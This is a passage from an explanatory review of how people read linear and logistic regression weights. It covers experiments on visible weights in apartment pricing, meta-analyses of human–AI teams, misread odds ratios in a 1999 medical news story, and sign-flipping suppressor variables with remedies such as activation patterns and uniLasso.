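| 726 square feet | Yes | $1.27m | $1.27m |
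| 350 square feet | No | $1.03m | $0.92m |
| 350 square feet | Yes | $0.89m | $0.84m |

As before, when neither group was warned, people who saw the weights corrected the model less than people who didn't, by $110,000 on each apartment. With a warning, the difference disappeared for the larger apartment and fell to $50,000 for the smaller one, where it was no longer statistically significant.

In the first experiment, visible weights raised the two-feature groups' estimates for the 726-square-foot apartment by $120,000. Here, participants had no guess to anchor on, and the increase was $110,000. If anchoring on the guess had caused much of the original effect, the increase should have shrunk by more than $10,000.

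### Whether information overload explains the result

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights made people overlook the odd layouts by adding numbers to the screen, which made the number of bathrooms easier to miss. They call this information overload, meaning a crowded display rather than strain on working memory.

Several results fit this explanation. The gap closed when people had to study each apartment before seeing the model, and it closed or narrowed when a warning showed them where to look. The warning also helped people more if they could see the weights. It lowered their estimates for the larger apartment by $160,000, compared with $50,000 for the others, as expected if they had been missing more. The post hoc finding that people with eight visible weights did worst on ordinary apartments also fits.

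Other results don't fit well with crowding as the cause. If it were, showing eight weights should do more damage than showing two, but on the three-bathroom apartment it did not. In the first experiment, making the weights visible raised the average estimate by $120,000 with two features and by $130,000 with eight. In the second, the increase was $14,000 in both cases. People with eight visible weights gave more sensible prices than people with two. The fourth experiment found the full effect with a display that added only two weights and a constant, which is not much extra information.

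The weights may instead have made the high price look justified. The instructions for the visible two-feature model told participants, "Each bathroom is worth $350,000." Someone who takes that as a fact about New York property will find $1.5 million reasonable for an apartment with three bathrooms, and may even feel that they have checked the price. People who see only the total don't have this reason to accept it. This would explain why two weights did as much harm as eight. It is also consistent with the effect of the warning, which drew attention to the layout and also told people to take it into consideration, giving them a reason to doubt the formula.

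The four experiments cannot establish whether overload is the cause, because they recorded only people's answers. The researchers acknowledge that they collected no data on how participants reasoned, for example by asking them to think aloud. Showing some people an equal number of irrelevant figures would be a fairly direct test. If overload is the cause, those figures should impair people as much as the weights do.

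The paper's practical suggestions are sensible whichever explanation is right. It recommends asking people for their own estimate first, hiding the weights until someone asks for them, and warning users about unusual cases. Warnings would be harder to give in practice than in the experiment, because the researchers wrote theirs for apartments they had designed to fool the model. A real system would have to detect unusual cases, and it would miss some and flag some ordinary ones.

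The visible weights did help the researchers. They came up with the three-bathroom apartment after seeing that the formula added $350,000 to the price for another bathroom, however small the apartment was. This would have been harder with a hidden model. But the experiments tested only how people use weights while pricing one apartment after another, which is a different task from looking for flaws in a model. They also tested only lay people, in short sessions, with one kind of model and one kind of decision.

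### Whether explanations improve joint decisions in general

Participants in the apartment experiments did better with the model than without it, but worse than the model alone. This is typical. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It reported differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23.

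Combining people with an AI lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better, and raised it by 0.46 compared with the people alone when the people were better. In one task with photographs of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and people with the AI's help 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to ignore advice about it. The model was far better than the participants on ordinary apartments, and their adjustments did harm, which fits this explanation.

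Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work. The finding applies only loosely to linear weights, since it pools explanations of all kinds. It also compares experiments that differ in many ways besides the explanation. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes the evidence on how lists of features affect accuracy as insufficient, especially for decisions based on tables of data such as the apartment listings.

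Explanations can also help in some tasks and not in others even when their average effect is near zero. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies to estimate how much each explanation could have added to what people already knew. Explanations improved decisions when the task was to spot deceptive texts. They hardly helped people judge whether a text was positive or negative, a task where they contained little that people couldn't see for themselves. The failure with the three-bathroom apartment was different, because the fact people needed was already on everyone's screen and the weights didn't help them use it.

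People may also need to find out when an explanation accompanies a wrong answer. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and recorded whether participants were told the correct answer after each case. Only ten papers included such feedback. With explanations but no feedback, people using AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.31. With both, they did better by 0.30, though this figure rests on 24 results and its margin of error includes zero. None of the studies varied only the feedback, so other differences between them may explain the result.

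Participants in the apartment experiments learned the real prices of the practice apartments. But every one-bedroom apartment among them had one bathroom, so participants couldn't have learned from practice that the model overprices extra bathrooms in small apartments. Feedback helps people recognise the mistakes they see while learning, so it is less useful for rare mistakes, which they mostly don't see.

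The newest synthesis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, is more favourable to explanations. They used AI agents to find and code 420 papers on people working with generative AI. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (by 0.35). This time, AI improved people's performance more when it gave an explanation. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and excluded simple predictive models like the apartment regression.

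People who gain more from an AI's advice, compared with working alone, may just be accepting more of it rather than judging it better. To distinguish the two, an experiment has to report results separately for cases where the AI is wrong, as the apartment experiments did.

Explanations written by language models have not clearly helped people outperform the AI advising them. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people given a neutral written explanation and lower among those given explanations designed to persuade.

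There is better support for having people judge a case before they see the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a method that combines independent judgments from a person and an AI. It was more accurate than giving people AI advice with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons. In a study of skin specialists, adding explanations to the AI's advice didn't help, while combining independent judgments raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. The method did worse only on fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right 51% of the time and so had almost nothing to contribute.

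## Logistic regression weights read by AI practitioners and doctors

In the apartment model, an extra bathroom added $350,000 to the predicted price of any apartment. A logistic regression weight has no such fixed effect on the predicted probability. The same change in a feature can raise one person's predicted risk by 38 percentage points and another's by less than one. Readers who don't know this will misread the weight, and working out its effect takes some awkward arithmetic even for those who do.

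### From a weight to a probability

The terms of a logistic regression add up to a sum in log-odds:

s = intercept + weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

The sum s can be any number, whereas a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. A probability of 75%, for example, means odds of 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 and log-odds of about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3. Solving log(p / (1 − p)) = s for the probability p gives

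p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Plotted against s, this is an S-shaped curve, almost flat near 0% and 100% and steepest at 50%.

When a feature rises by one unit, s rises by that feature's weight. Because s is the logarithm of the odds, this multiplies the odds by e^weight, a factor called the odds ratio. The odds ratio is the same for everyone, but the change in probability depends on the person's starting probability.

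*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people who want to know how a one-unit increase in some feature would change their risk. The model gives Alice a risk of 10% and Bob a risk of 25%, and anyone at 50% or above counts as high-risk. Both learn that the feature's weight is 1.61. Since e^1.61 is about 5, the increase would multiply their odds by 5. Alice's odds would rise from 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.111 to 0.556, which is a risk of 0.556 / 1.556 = 36%. Bob's would rise from 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.333 to 1.667, which is a risk of 1.667 / 2.667 = 62.5%, so only Bob would become high-risk.

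The table shows what the same weight does from other starting points.

| Risk before | Odds before | Odds after | Risk after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0101 | 0.0505 | 4.8% | +3.8 |
| 10% (Alice) | 0.111 | 0.556 | 35.7% | +25.7 |
| 25% (Bob) | 0.333 | 1.667 | 62.5% | +37.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 83.3% | +33.3 |
| 90% | 9 | 45 | 97.8% | +7.8 |
| 99% | 99 | 495 | 99.8% | +0.8 |

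The example first appeared, without the names, in *Rethinking Log Odds*, a paper from the same team. In it, Dervovic, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) described an increase "of approximately 0.625" in the second person's risk, but 0.625 is his new risk and the increase is 0.375. Even specialists who have just done the calculation can easily make this mistake. The 2024 version corrects it.

Charts of contributions have the same problem when they use the log-odds scale. A one-unit increase in a feature would add 1.61 to its bar on both Alice's and Bob's charts, but neither of them could tell from the bars how many percentage points this adds to the predicted probability.

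### AI staff at a bank

Dervovic and his co-authors at JPMorgan tested whether colleagues who build AI systems could read such weights. They sent a questionnaire to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at the firm and got 46 responses. They analysed the answers of the 36 people who completed the training examples and answered more than 35% of the test scenarios.

Each of the six scenarios had two small models that used the same two features. Model B was a logistic regression, and Model A was a linearised version of it, with weights that give changes in probability directly. Respondents saw both sets of weights, the values of the features and the two outputs. They were then told that one feature had changed by a stated amount. For each model, they answered whether the output would go up or down, and whether the change would be around 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. They could also answer "I don't know"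 to the question about size.

In one scenario, a feature with a weight of 0.058 in Model A and 0.301 in Model B rose by 3.455. Model A's output therefore rises by 0.058 × 3.455 = 0.20. For Model B, multiplying the weight by the increase gives a rise of 1.04 in log-odds, which takes the output from 0.088 to 0.214, so the best answer is "around 0.1". Another scenario had the same weights and increase. Model A's output again rises by 0.20, but Model B's starts at 0.686 and rises by 0.17, so the best answer for Model B is "around 0.2".

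Respondents were much better at judging the size of a change with the linearised weights. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 23 to 50 percentage points. Most answers were right with the linearised model, but only a few were right with the logistic model, where "I don't know" was the most common answer, followed by wrong answers.

The gain was smaller for the direction of the change, between 3 and 16 points. Any gain here is a little surprising, because the two models' weights always have the same signs, and anyone who went by the signs would have given the same answer for both.

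At the end, Dervovic and colleagues asked which model was easier to reason about. Thirteen people chose the linearised model and one chose the logistic model, but most chose neither. Many apparently didn't feel they had understood one model much better than the other.

The biggest limitation is that respondents didn't know what kind of models they were looking at. The researchers withheld this to avoid creating expectations about how the models would behave, so respondents had to work out each formula from the training examples. This is much easier for Model A. In one example, a feature fell by one unit at a time. Model A's output went from 0.500 to 0.384 to 0.267, in steps that match its weight of 0.116. Model B's output went from 0.500 to 0.353 to 0.230, though its weight was 0.605. A practitioner who knows that 0.605 is a logistic weight can put it into the logistic formula, but without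 that knowledge the weight is hard to relate to the outputs.

Other details of the questionnaire may have widened the gap. The instructions suggested relying on intuition, although they allowed calculators. The answer options also suited Model A, whose output changed by exactly 0.20 in the two scenarios above, while Model B's changes of 0.13 and 0.17 fell between the options. (The main text says that respondents had no reason to think the models were related. The questionnaire told them that a mathematical transformation connected the two, though this probably didn't help anyone much.)

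The abstract concludes that skilled people can't reliably reproduce what a small logistic regression does when they have its weights. The experiment supports this only for people who work mostly by intuition and don't know that the model is logistic. Telling them would probably reduce their errors but not eliminate them, because few people can evaluate the S-shaped curve in their heads. The sample was also small, and all the participants were volunteers from the company that employed the linearised model's inventors.

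### A straight line in place of the curve

The linearised model replaces the S-shaped curve with a sloping line between two flat pieces:

risk = 0.5 + s / 5.2

If the result is below 0, the model outputs 0, and if it is above 1, it outputs 1. Dervovic and colleagues prove that this line, with 5.2 as the rounded constant, has the smallest squared error of any approximation made of three straight pieces. Dividing each logistic weight by 5.2 gives the new weight, so nobody has to retrain the model. The weight of 1.61 becomes 0.31, so a one-unit increase adds 31 percentage points to anybody's risk, as long as the result stays between 0 and 1.

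The paper adds these 31 points to Alice's 10% and Bob's 25% and gets 41% and 56%. But the linearised model would also change their starting risks, to about 8% for Alice and 29% for Bob, and the increase would then take them to 39% and 60%. The logistic model gave 36% and 62.5%. Alice ends up low-risk and Bob high-risk in all three calculations.

If a lender uses the linearised model to make decisions, its weights describe exactly how it assesses applicants. If the lender keeps using the logistic model and only displays the linearised weights, those weights are a surrogate explanation, and the risks calculated from them can be wrong by up to 7 percentage points.

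Linearising a model reduces its accuracy only slightly by the paper's measures. Dervovic and colleagues compared models on 24 lending and bankruptcy datasets using a score called AUC. In lending, AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to a randomly chosen one who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Linearising left the score unchanged to three decimal places for logistic regression and lowered it by 0.003 for two more flexible models that also add up their terms in log-odds.

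This is weaker evidence than it looks. AUC depends only on how a model ranks people, and linearising a logistic regression keeps the ranking the same except where several people end up at exactly 0 or 1. The AUC of plain logistic regression also had little room to fall on some of the data, because it was already near chance, between 0.50 and 0.56, on 12 of the 13 portions of data from the loan company Lending Club.

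Calibration is a better test because it measures whether events with a predicted risk of 30% happen about 30% of the time. Linearising usually made calibration slightly worse, typically raising the average calibration error by about 0.005 and the largest error by about 0.03. For plain logistic regression, neither increase was statistically significant.

The approximation fails at the extremes, where the linearised model outputs exactly 0 if the logistic model predicts less than about 7%, and exactly 1 if it predicts more than about 93%. With the more flexible models, this happened to roughly 80% of predictions on the Lending Club data. For the person in the table whose risk rises from 1% to 4.8%, the linearised model would output 0 both times. That would be a serious defect for a lender whose borrowers mostly have default risks of a few per cent, or for a doctor weighing a rare complication.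 Dervovic and colleagues suggest making the sloping piece longer, which makes the approximation worse elsewhere, or stopping the output just short of 0 and 1, which still gives everyone at the extreme the same risk.

### Working the formula by hand

The JPMorgan respondents had weights but no formula. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues gave 1,000 online workers the whole procedure step by step and asked them to carry it out. Each person worked through a logistic regression, a decision tree (a flow chart of yes-no questions) and a small neural network with three hidden units. The researchers trained the models on invented data with two to five features, so nobody could use outside knowledge.

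For the logistic regression, participants filled in a worksheet. They multiplied each input by its weight, then added up the results and the intercept. They put the total into 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total)), which the instructions suggested typing into Google's search bar, and answered "yes" if the result was above 0.5. The formula was not necessary, because the result is above 0.5 exactly when the total is positive.

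They then answered a "what if" question by giving the model's new answer after a slight change to one input. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blank worksheet for redoing them. The table shows the share of correct answers among the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried.

| Model | Calculating the output | "What if" question | Both correct |
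|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy on each question. The neural network took noticeably longer to calculate than the other two models, in some cases more than 30 minutes. Time rose with the number of operations a model required. For every model, the "what if" questions took much less time than the calculations, which suggests that people weren't redoing the whole calculation.

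Slack and colleagues conclude that decision trees and logistic regression are interpretable in this limited sense and that neural networks are not. Their standard is that people do better than guessing on both questions, which they describe as a lower bound. This bound is very low, because if everyone who couldn't do the calculation had guessed, 64% correct answers would mean that only about 27% of people had managed the logistic regression, compared with 54% for the tree. These estimates are rough, since a person can make an arithmetic mistake and still get the right yes or no. On the calculation, the difference between logistic regression and the neural network could easily be due to chance. The tree probably did better because following a flow chart takes only comparisons.

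The errors in this experiment came from multiplying and adding, which linear regression also requires. Participants didn't have to understand what a probability meant or how much it would change. The S-shaped curve of logistic regression is therefore an extra difficulty for lay readers, many of whom already get the sum wrong.

### An odds ratio of 0.6 in the news

Medical researchers usually convert each logistic weight into an odds ratio so that their readers don't have to. In 1999, American newspapers misread one of these odds ratios and reported a difference between patients as several times larger than it was.

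In *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians’ Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization* (1999), Schulman, Berlin and colleagues had 720 primary-care doctors each watch a recorded interview with an actor playing a patient with chest pain. The patients were black or white, male or female, and aged 55 or 70, and the actors wore identical gowns and read from the same scripts. Each doctor then decided whether to refer the patient for cardiac catheterisation, an examination in which a thin tube is threaded into the heart. A logistic regression gave an odds ratio for referral of 0.6, equivalent to a weight of about −0.51, both for black patients compared with white patients and for women compared with men.

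*USA Today* reported that black people and women were "40% less likely" to get a referral, according to California Healthline's *MINORITY HEALTH* digest of February 1999. *Hidden*, a later review of unclear research reporting, reports that the *New York Times* and other outlets also used the figure.

According to a table in the original article, doctors referred 90.6% of white patients and 84.7% of black patients, and the rates for men and women were the same two numbers. The odds of referral were 0.906 / 0.094 = 9.64 for white patients and 0.847 / 0.153 = 5.54 for black patients. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 0.57, which rounds to 0.6. Dividing the probabilities instead gives the risk ratio, 0.847 / 0.906 = 0.93. Black patients were about 7% less likely to get a referral, a difference of 6 percentage points. If they had been 40% less likely, doctors would have referred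 54% of them.

The newspapers' interpretation would have been nearly right if referrals had been rare. The table shows the effect of an odds ratio of 0.6 at different starting rates.

| Rate in the comparison group | Rate with an odds ratio of 0.6 | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2% | 40% |
| 10% | 6.25% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 90.6% | 85.3% | 6% |

*Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* suggests that an odds ratio can approximate a risk ratio when the outcome occurs in less than roughly 10% of people. Its example is a drug trial in which 85% of treated patients survive and 70% of the others do. The odds ratio is 2.4, but the treated patients are only 1.2 times as likely to survive.

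Schulman and colleagues' abstract gave the odds ratios without the referral rates, so even a reporter who understood odds couldn't have converted the odds ratios to risk ratios from the abstract alone.

In July 1999 the same journal published a critique by three doctors, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch, which Dartmouth Medical School summarises in *Dartmouth Researchers Urge Caution in Communicating Results to Public* (1999). The three critics blamed the article and its reviewers more than the press, which had mostly "reported what they were told". They also objected to comparing all black patients with all white patients. Doctors had referred white men, white women and black men at the same rate, 91%, and only black women at a lower rate, which the summary gives as 78% (the averages in the original article imply almost 79%). Finally, they objected to the assumption that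 a referral is always the best care.

Schulman and colleagues had reported an odds ratio of 0.4 for black women compared with white men. But the evidence that race mattered differently for women and men was borderline, with a p-value of 0.06. According to California Healthline's July digest, the researchers accepted that the odds ratios had probably caused confusion, and the journal's editors took responsibility for the exaggeration. The president of the Association of Black Cardiologists replied that the difference for black women mattered however anyone reported it.

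Saying that black patients were "7% less likely" to be referred can also mislead. Doctors did not refer 15.3% of black patients and 9.4% of white patients, so black patients were 63% more likely to miss out. Black women were more than twice as likely to miss out as white men. The difference therefore looks small or large depending on whether the risk ratio is calculated from referrals or missed referrals. Odds ratios avoid this problem, an advantage Cummings notes in *The Relative Merits of Risk Ratios and Odds Ratios*. The odds ratio for missing out is one divided by the odds ratio for referral, or about 1.7 here. This helps statisticians, but not readers who mistake odds for probabilities. Printing both referral rates, as Schwartz and her colleagues recommended, lets readers make whichever comparison they care about.

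The episode doesn't show what share of doctors would misread an odds ratio, because it was not an experiment. PR News' *Media needs better clarification of controversial medical research* reports that even the US Surgeon General confused odds with probability, and that the July clarification got far less coverage than the original story. The evidence about medical researchers is better. *What's the Risk* (George, Stead and Ganti, 2020) cites one review that found odds ratios misinterpreted as risk ratios in 26% of studies in obstetrics and gynaecology, and another that found the same mistake in 23.2% of studies on obesity. Many of the people who wrote those studies were presumably doctors, and they misread numbers they had calculated themselves.

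Researchers still report logistic weights in different ways. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026), which tests language models on financial questions, warns that its weights are not fixed changes in probability and converts them into odds ratios. A weight of 0.332 for each additional reasoning step becomes an odds ratio of 1.39, or 39% higher odds of a correct answer. One more step would therefore raise a 50% chance of a correct answer to 58%, and a 90% chance to just under 93%. A reader who mistakes the 39% for a change in probability would greatly overestimate the effect in both cases.

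*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) uses average marginal effects instead. For a yes-no feature, the researchers calculate each case's predicted probability with and without the feature, then average the differences. The result is in percentage points, which most people can read, but it averages over people who start at different places on the curve. For Alice and Bob it would be about 32 points, which is too high for Alice and too low for Bob. To tell each of them what the change would do, a lender has to run the model twice per person and show both risks, 10% and 36% for Alice and 25% and 62.5% for Bob.

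## Weights whose sign looks wrong

People who misjudge the size of a weight may still trust its sign, and the sign can mislead them too. In both linear and logistic regression, a feature that rises with the outcome can get a negative weight even when the data and the fitting are correct.

Suppose a company predicts the prices of flats from floor area and number of rooms. It standardises all three quantities, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Price has a correlation of 0.6 with area and 0.4 with rooms, and the correlation between area and rooms is 0.8. The best-fitting weights then satisfy two equations:

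0.6 = area weight + 0.8 × rooms weight

0.4 = 0.8 × area weight + rooms weight

Solving them gives

area weight = (0.6 − 0.8 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.78

rooms weight = (0.4 − 0.8 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.8²) = −0.22

Flats that are one standard deviation above the mean in rooms are, on average, 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in area. Their extra area adds 0.8 × 0.78 = 0.62 to the predicted price, but they sell for only 0.4 above the mean, so the formula subtracts 0.22 for the rooms. When all three correlations are positive, a feature's weight is negative whenever its correlation with the outcome is smaller than the product of the other two correlations. Here 0.4 is less than 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

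Textbooks describe a weight as the effect of a feature with the other features held constant. Here, the weight for rooms compares flats of the same floor area, where more rooms means smaller rooms. Flats with more rooms sell for more overall, but for less than equally large flats with fewer rooms. The weight describes only the second fact, but a reader who sees "rooms: −0.22" will probably think of the first, because in most flats people have seen, extra rooms came with extra space. The comparison is also unusual. If the features are normally distributed, only about 5% of average-sized flats have a room count a full standard deviation above average. With ten features, the reader has to imagine two flats that differ in one feature and match in the other nine.

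### What a baseball player should earn

Pazzani and Bay (1999), in *The Independent Sign Bias*, tested whether people accept formulas with such weights. They fitted a regression to the 1992 salaries of 270 professional baseball players, in thousands of dollars, using statistics from the 1991 season:

salary = −180 + 10 × runs + 5 × hits + 0.9 × on-base percentage + 15 × home runs + 14 × runs batted in − 0.8 × batting average − 18 × doubles − 39 × triples

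Doubles and triples are hits that take the batter to second or third base, so they are worth more to a team than singles. Pazzani and Bay remark that a player who followed this formula literally would always stop at first base, but that assumes his other statistics would stay the same. A player on second base is more likely to score, and if hitting a double instead of a single led to one more run and one more run batted in, the formula would add 24 and subtract 18.

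They proposed three procedures that prevent flipped signs and compared them with two standard ones. The participants were 47 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, who knew at least a little about baseball and got extra credit in an artificial intelligence course. Each imagined being a player's agent and rated 15 formulas, three from each procedure, from −3 to +3 on how willing they were to use the formula as a rough estimate of a salary. The table's last column gives the typical error (root mean squared) on players the procedure had not used for fitting.

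| Procedure | How it chooses the weights | Average rating | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | Best fit | −0.82 | $935,000 |
| Independent sign regression | Best fit in which no weight has the opposite sign to the feature's own correlation | +0.60 | $925,000 |
| Mean coefficient regression | Fits each feature alone, then divides its weight by the number of features | +0.85 | $983,000 |
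| Stepwise regression | Adds features one at a time while they clearly improve the fit | −1.09 | $915,000 |
| Independent sign forward regression | Stepwise, but skips features that would cause a flipped sign | −0.11 | $913,000 |

Each procedure that prevented flipped signs got clearly higher ratings than its standard counterpart. The comparison between ordinary and mean coefficient regression is the most useful, because both keep all eight features, while independent sign regression typically kept four to six and so also produced shorter formulas. Students don't seem to have liked those formulas for being short, though, since they were lukewarm about even shorter ones, such as the independent sign forward regression formula that used just runs and runs batted in, both with sensible signs.

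The procedure the students liked best was also the least accurate of the five. On another dataset, about the fuel consumption of cars, its squared error was almost three times that of ordinary regression. The students had no information about accuracy, but their preference shows that a formula's plausibility is a poor guide to how well it predicts.

Independent sign regression is a better compromise. Pazzani and Bay tried it on six datasets, and it predicted new cases more accurately than ordinary regression on five of them. On the sixth, about housing costs, its squared error was 16% higher. Ordinary regression had at least one flipped sign on every dataset. In one dataset, it predicted lower quality ratings for university computer science departments whose staff published more, although publishing more predicted higher ratings when it was the only feature used.

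The experiment measured whether students were willing to use a formula, not whether they understood it. A student who rejected a weight of −39 for triples may have misunderstood the weight, or may have understood it and thought it useless in a salary negotiation.

### Features that only cancel noise

A feature can get a large weight even if it has no relationship with the outcome. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain this with two sensors used to record brain activity. The first picks up the signal of interest plus interference from the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. If the signal is 3 and the heartbeat is 5, the sensors read 8 and 5, and subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal exactly. The best weights are therefore 1 and −1. Someone who takes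 the weights to show where the signal is will wrongly conclude that both sensors detect it equally strongly.

Statisticians call a feature like the second sensor a suppressor variable. Its weight isn't always negative. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the first sensor has a correlation of 0.83 with the experimental condition and the second has practically none, yet the best classifier gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first, with the same sign. Combining the two sensors raises the correlation to 0.92. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

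Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example. A doctor tests patients for diabetes by measuring their blood glucose, but they have eaten breakfast against instructions. The reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of the patients and has no connection with what they ate. With these numbers, the correct logistic regression is

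log-odds of diabetes = −43.7 + 0.4 × reading − 0.16 × carbohydrate

Suppose two patients each have a glucose reading of 130. One ate 100 grams of carbohydrate, which by itself would bring the expected reading to 125, and the model puts her risk of diabetes below 0.1%. The other ate 10 grams, which can't account for a reading of 130, and the model puts his risk at 99.9%. The negative weight on carbohydrate corrects the glucose reading for what the patient ate, and the model would be less accurate without it. A patient who sees that weight on a printout might conclude that eating a lot of carbohydrate protects against diabetes.

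Suppressors also complicate the search for discrimination. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model uses age to adjust the reading. A weight on age, or on a protected attribute such as race, can therefore reflect a correction of this kind. The weight alone doesn't settle whether the model treats older people worse. (A developer can also use correlated features deliberately, to move weight away from one that people would object to.)

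### Showing covariances in place of weights

Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to leave the model alone and display different numbers. For each feature, they calculate the covariance between the feature and the model's output, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. They call the result an activation pattern. In the heartbeat example, the output is the pure signal, so the second sensor's covariance with it is zero. For the flats, the covariances are

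area: 0.78 + 0.8 × (−0.22) = 0.6

rooms: 0.8 × 0.78 − 0.22 = 0.4

These are the correlations with price that we started from. Ordinary linear regression on standardised data always gives this result, so the display effectively lists how each feature, on its own, relates to the outcome.

Haufe and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated datasets with 64 sensors each, where they knew which sensors carried the signal. The map of weights from a plain logistic regression correlated with the true map at only 0.44. Two common ways of shrinking the weights during fitting raised the correlation to 0.65 and 0.76, while the activation patterns reached at least 0.96.

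Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, tested covariance-based explanations on people. Online workers judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, or sorted book descriptions into nine categories. A logistic regression had learned the same tasks from word frequencies, but the workers did not see its answers. Some workers saw plain text, while others saw text with three words highlighted. The researchers chose those words either by covariance or with LIME, which fits a small linear model around one case.

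| | No highlights | LIME | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: correct | 78.0% | 81.7% | 84.5% |
| Film reviews: seconds per review | 8.9 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Books: correct | 61.7% | 64.5% | 65.9% |
| Books: seconds per description | 8.7 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

No group saw words chosen by the model's own weights, so the experiment doesn't compare covariances with weights. LIME probably comes close to using the weights, since it estimates how the model's output changes when words are removed from a text. If so, covariances had a small advantage. But with covariance highlights on film reviews, workers' answers carried 1.2 times as much information about the model's predictions as about the correct answers, compared with 0.7 times without highlights. Schmidt and Biessmann take this as a sign that workers trusted the model too much. The three highlighted words also didn't show workers any negative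 weights, so we can't tell from the experiment whether covariances would help someone reading a formula.

The remedy makes the explanation less faithful to the model. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) argues that an activation pattern depends on the weights only through the model's predictions. Two models that make identical predictions on the available data get identical patterns, even if they combine the features differently and would disagree about an unusual case. For example, an owner may want to know how the company's model would change its valuation if she divided her living room in two. The covariance for rooms is positive, which suggests a higher valuation, but the model would lower it because she would be adding a room without adding floor area.

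Martin and Haufe propose a different attribution method, which uses a diagram of what causes what. It gives carbohydrate no importance for diabetes, which is correct if the question is about the disease. But a doctor who wants to know why the model gave two patients with equal readings such different risks still needs the weight of −0.16. The method also requires someone to know the diagram, and a lender with dozens of correlated features usually won't know it.

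### Forbidding unexpected signs

Pazzani and Bay's approach changes the model itself, so the printed weights still accurately describe the formula in use. Chatterjee, Hastie and Tibshirani (2025) revived the idea in *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression*. Their method, uniLasso, is a version of the lasso, which sets many weights to exactly zero. UniLasso first fits a separate model to each feature, then combines these models using multipliers that can't be negative, so every feature either keeps the sign it had when fitted alone or drops out.

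On data about car prices, seven of the lasso's weights had the opposite sign from the weight the same feature had on its own. For example, the width of the engine's cylinders had a weight of 17.6 on its own and −3.7 in the full model. UniLasso kept only five features and predicted about as well. Chatterjee and colleagues argue that when there are many features, many models are about equally accurate, so one may as well choose a model that people can interpret.

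The same fact should make readers cautious about the chosen model. In a cancer study with hundreds of biomarkers, the lasso selected twelve and made four errors on the test patients, while uniLasso selected nine and made three. Only two biomarkers appeared in both models. UniLasso's signs all looked sensible, but a doctor who took its list as the biomarkers that matter would have got a largely different list from the lasso, which was almost as accurate.

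Richland, Kiiskinen and colleagues (2025), in *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression for Biobank-Scale High-Dimensional Omics Data*, applied both methods to genetic data from 336,442 British people. In the lasso model of height, 6,698 of 55,038 weights (12%) had flipped signs. UniLasso removed all the flips and lowered the share of variation explained only from 71.3% to 70.7%. For body mass index, the share fell further, from 11.9% to 10.3%, although only 103 weights had flipped, so most of that loss probably comes from other parts of the procedure, such as dropping more features.

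Banning flipped signs increases prediction error when the model contains a strong suppressor. Chatterjee and colleagues constructed such a case, with two useful features and 18 irrelevant ones, and uniLasso's squared error was about twice the lasso's. By their formula, the second useful feature's relationship with the outcome on its own is exactly zero, although they describe it as positive. The feature is therefore a pure suppressor, and leaving it out doubles the error variance from 0.25 to 0.5.

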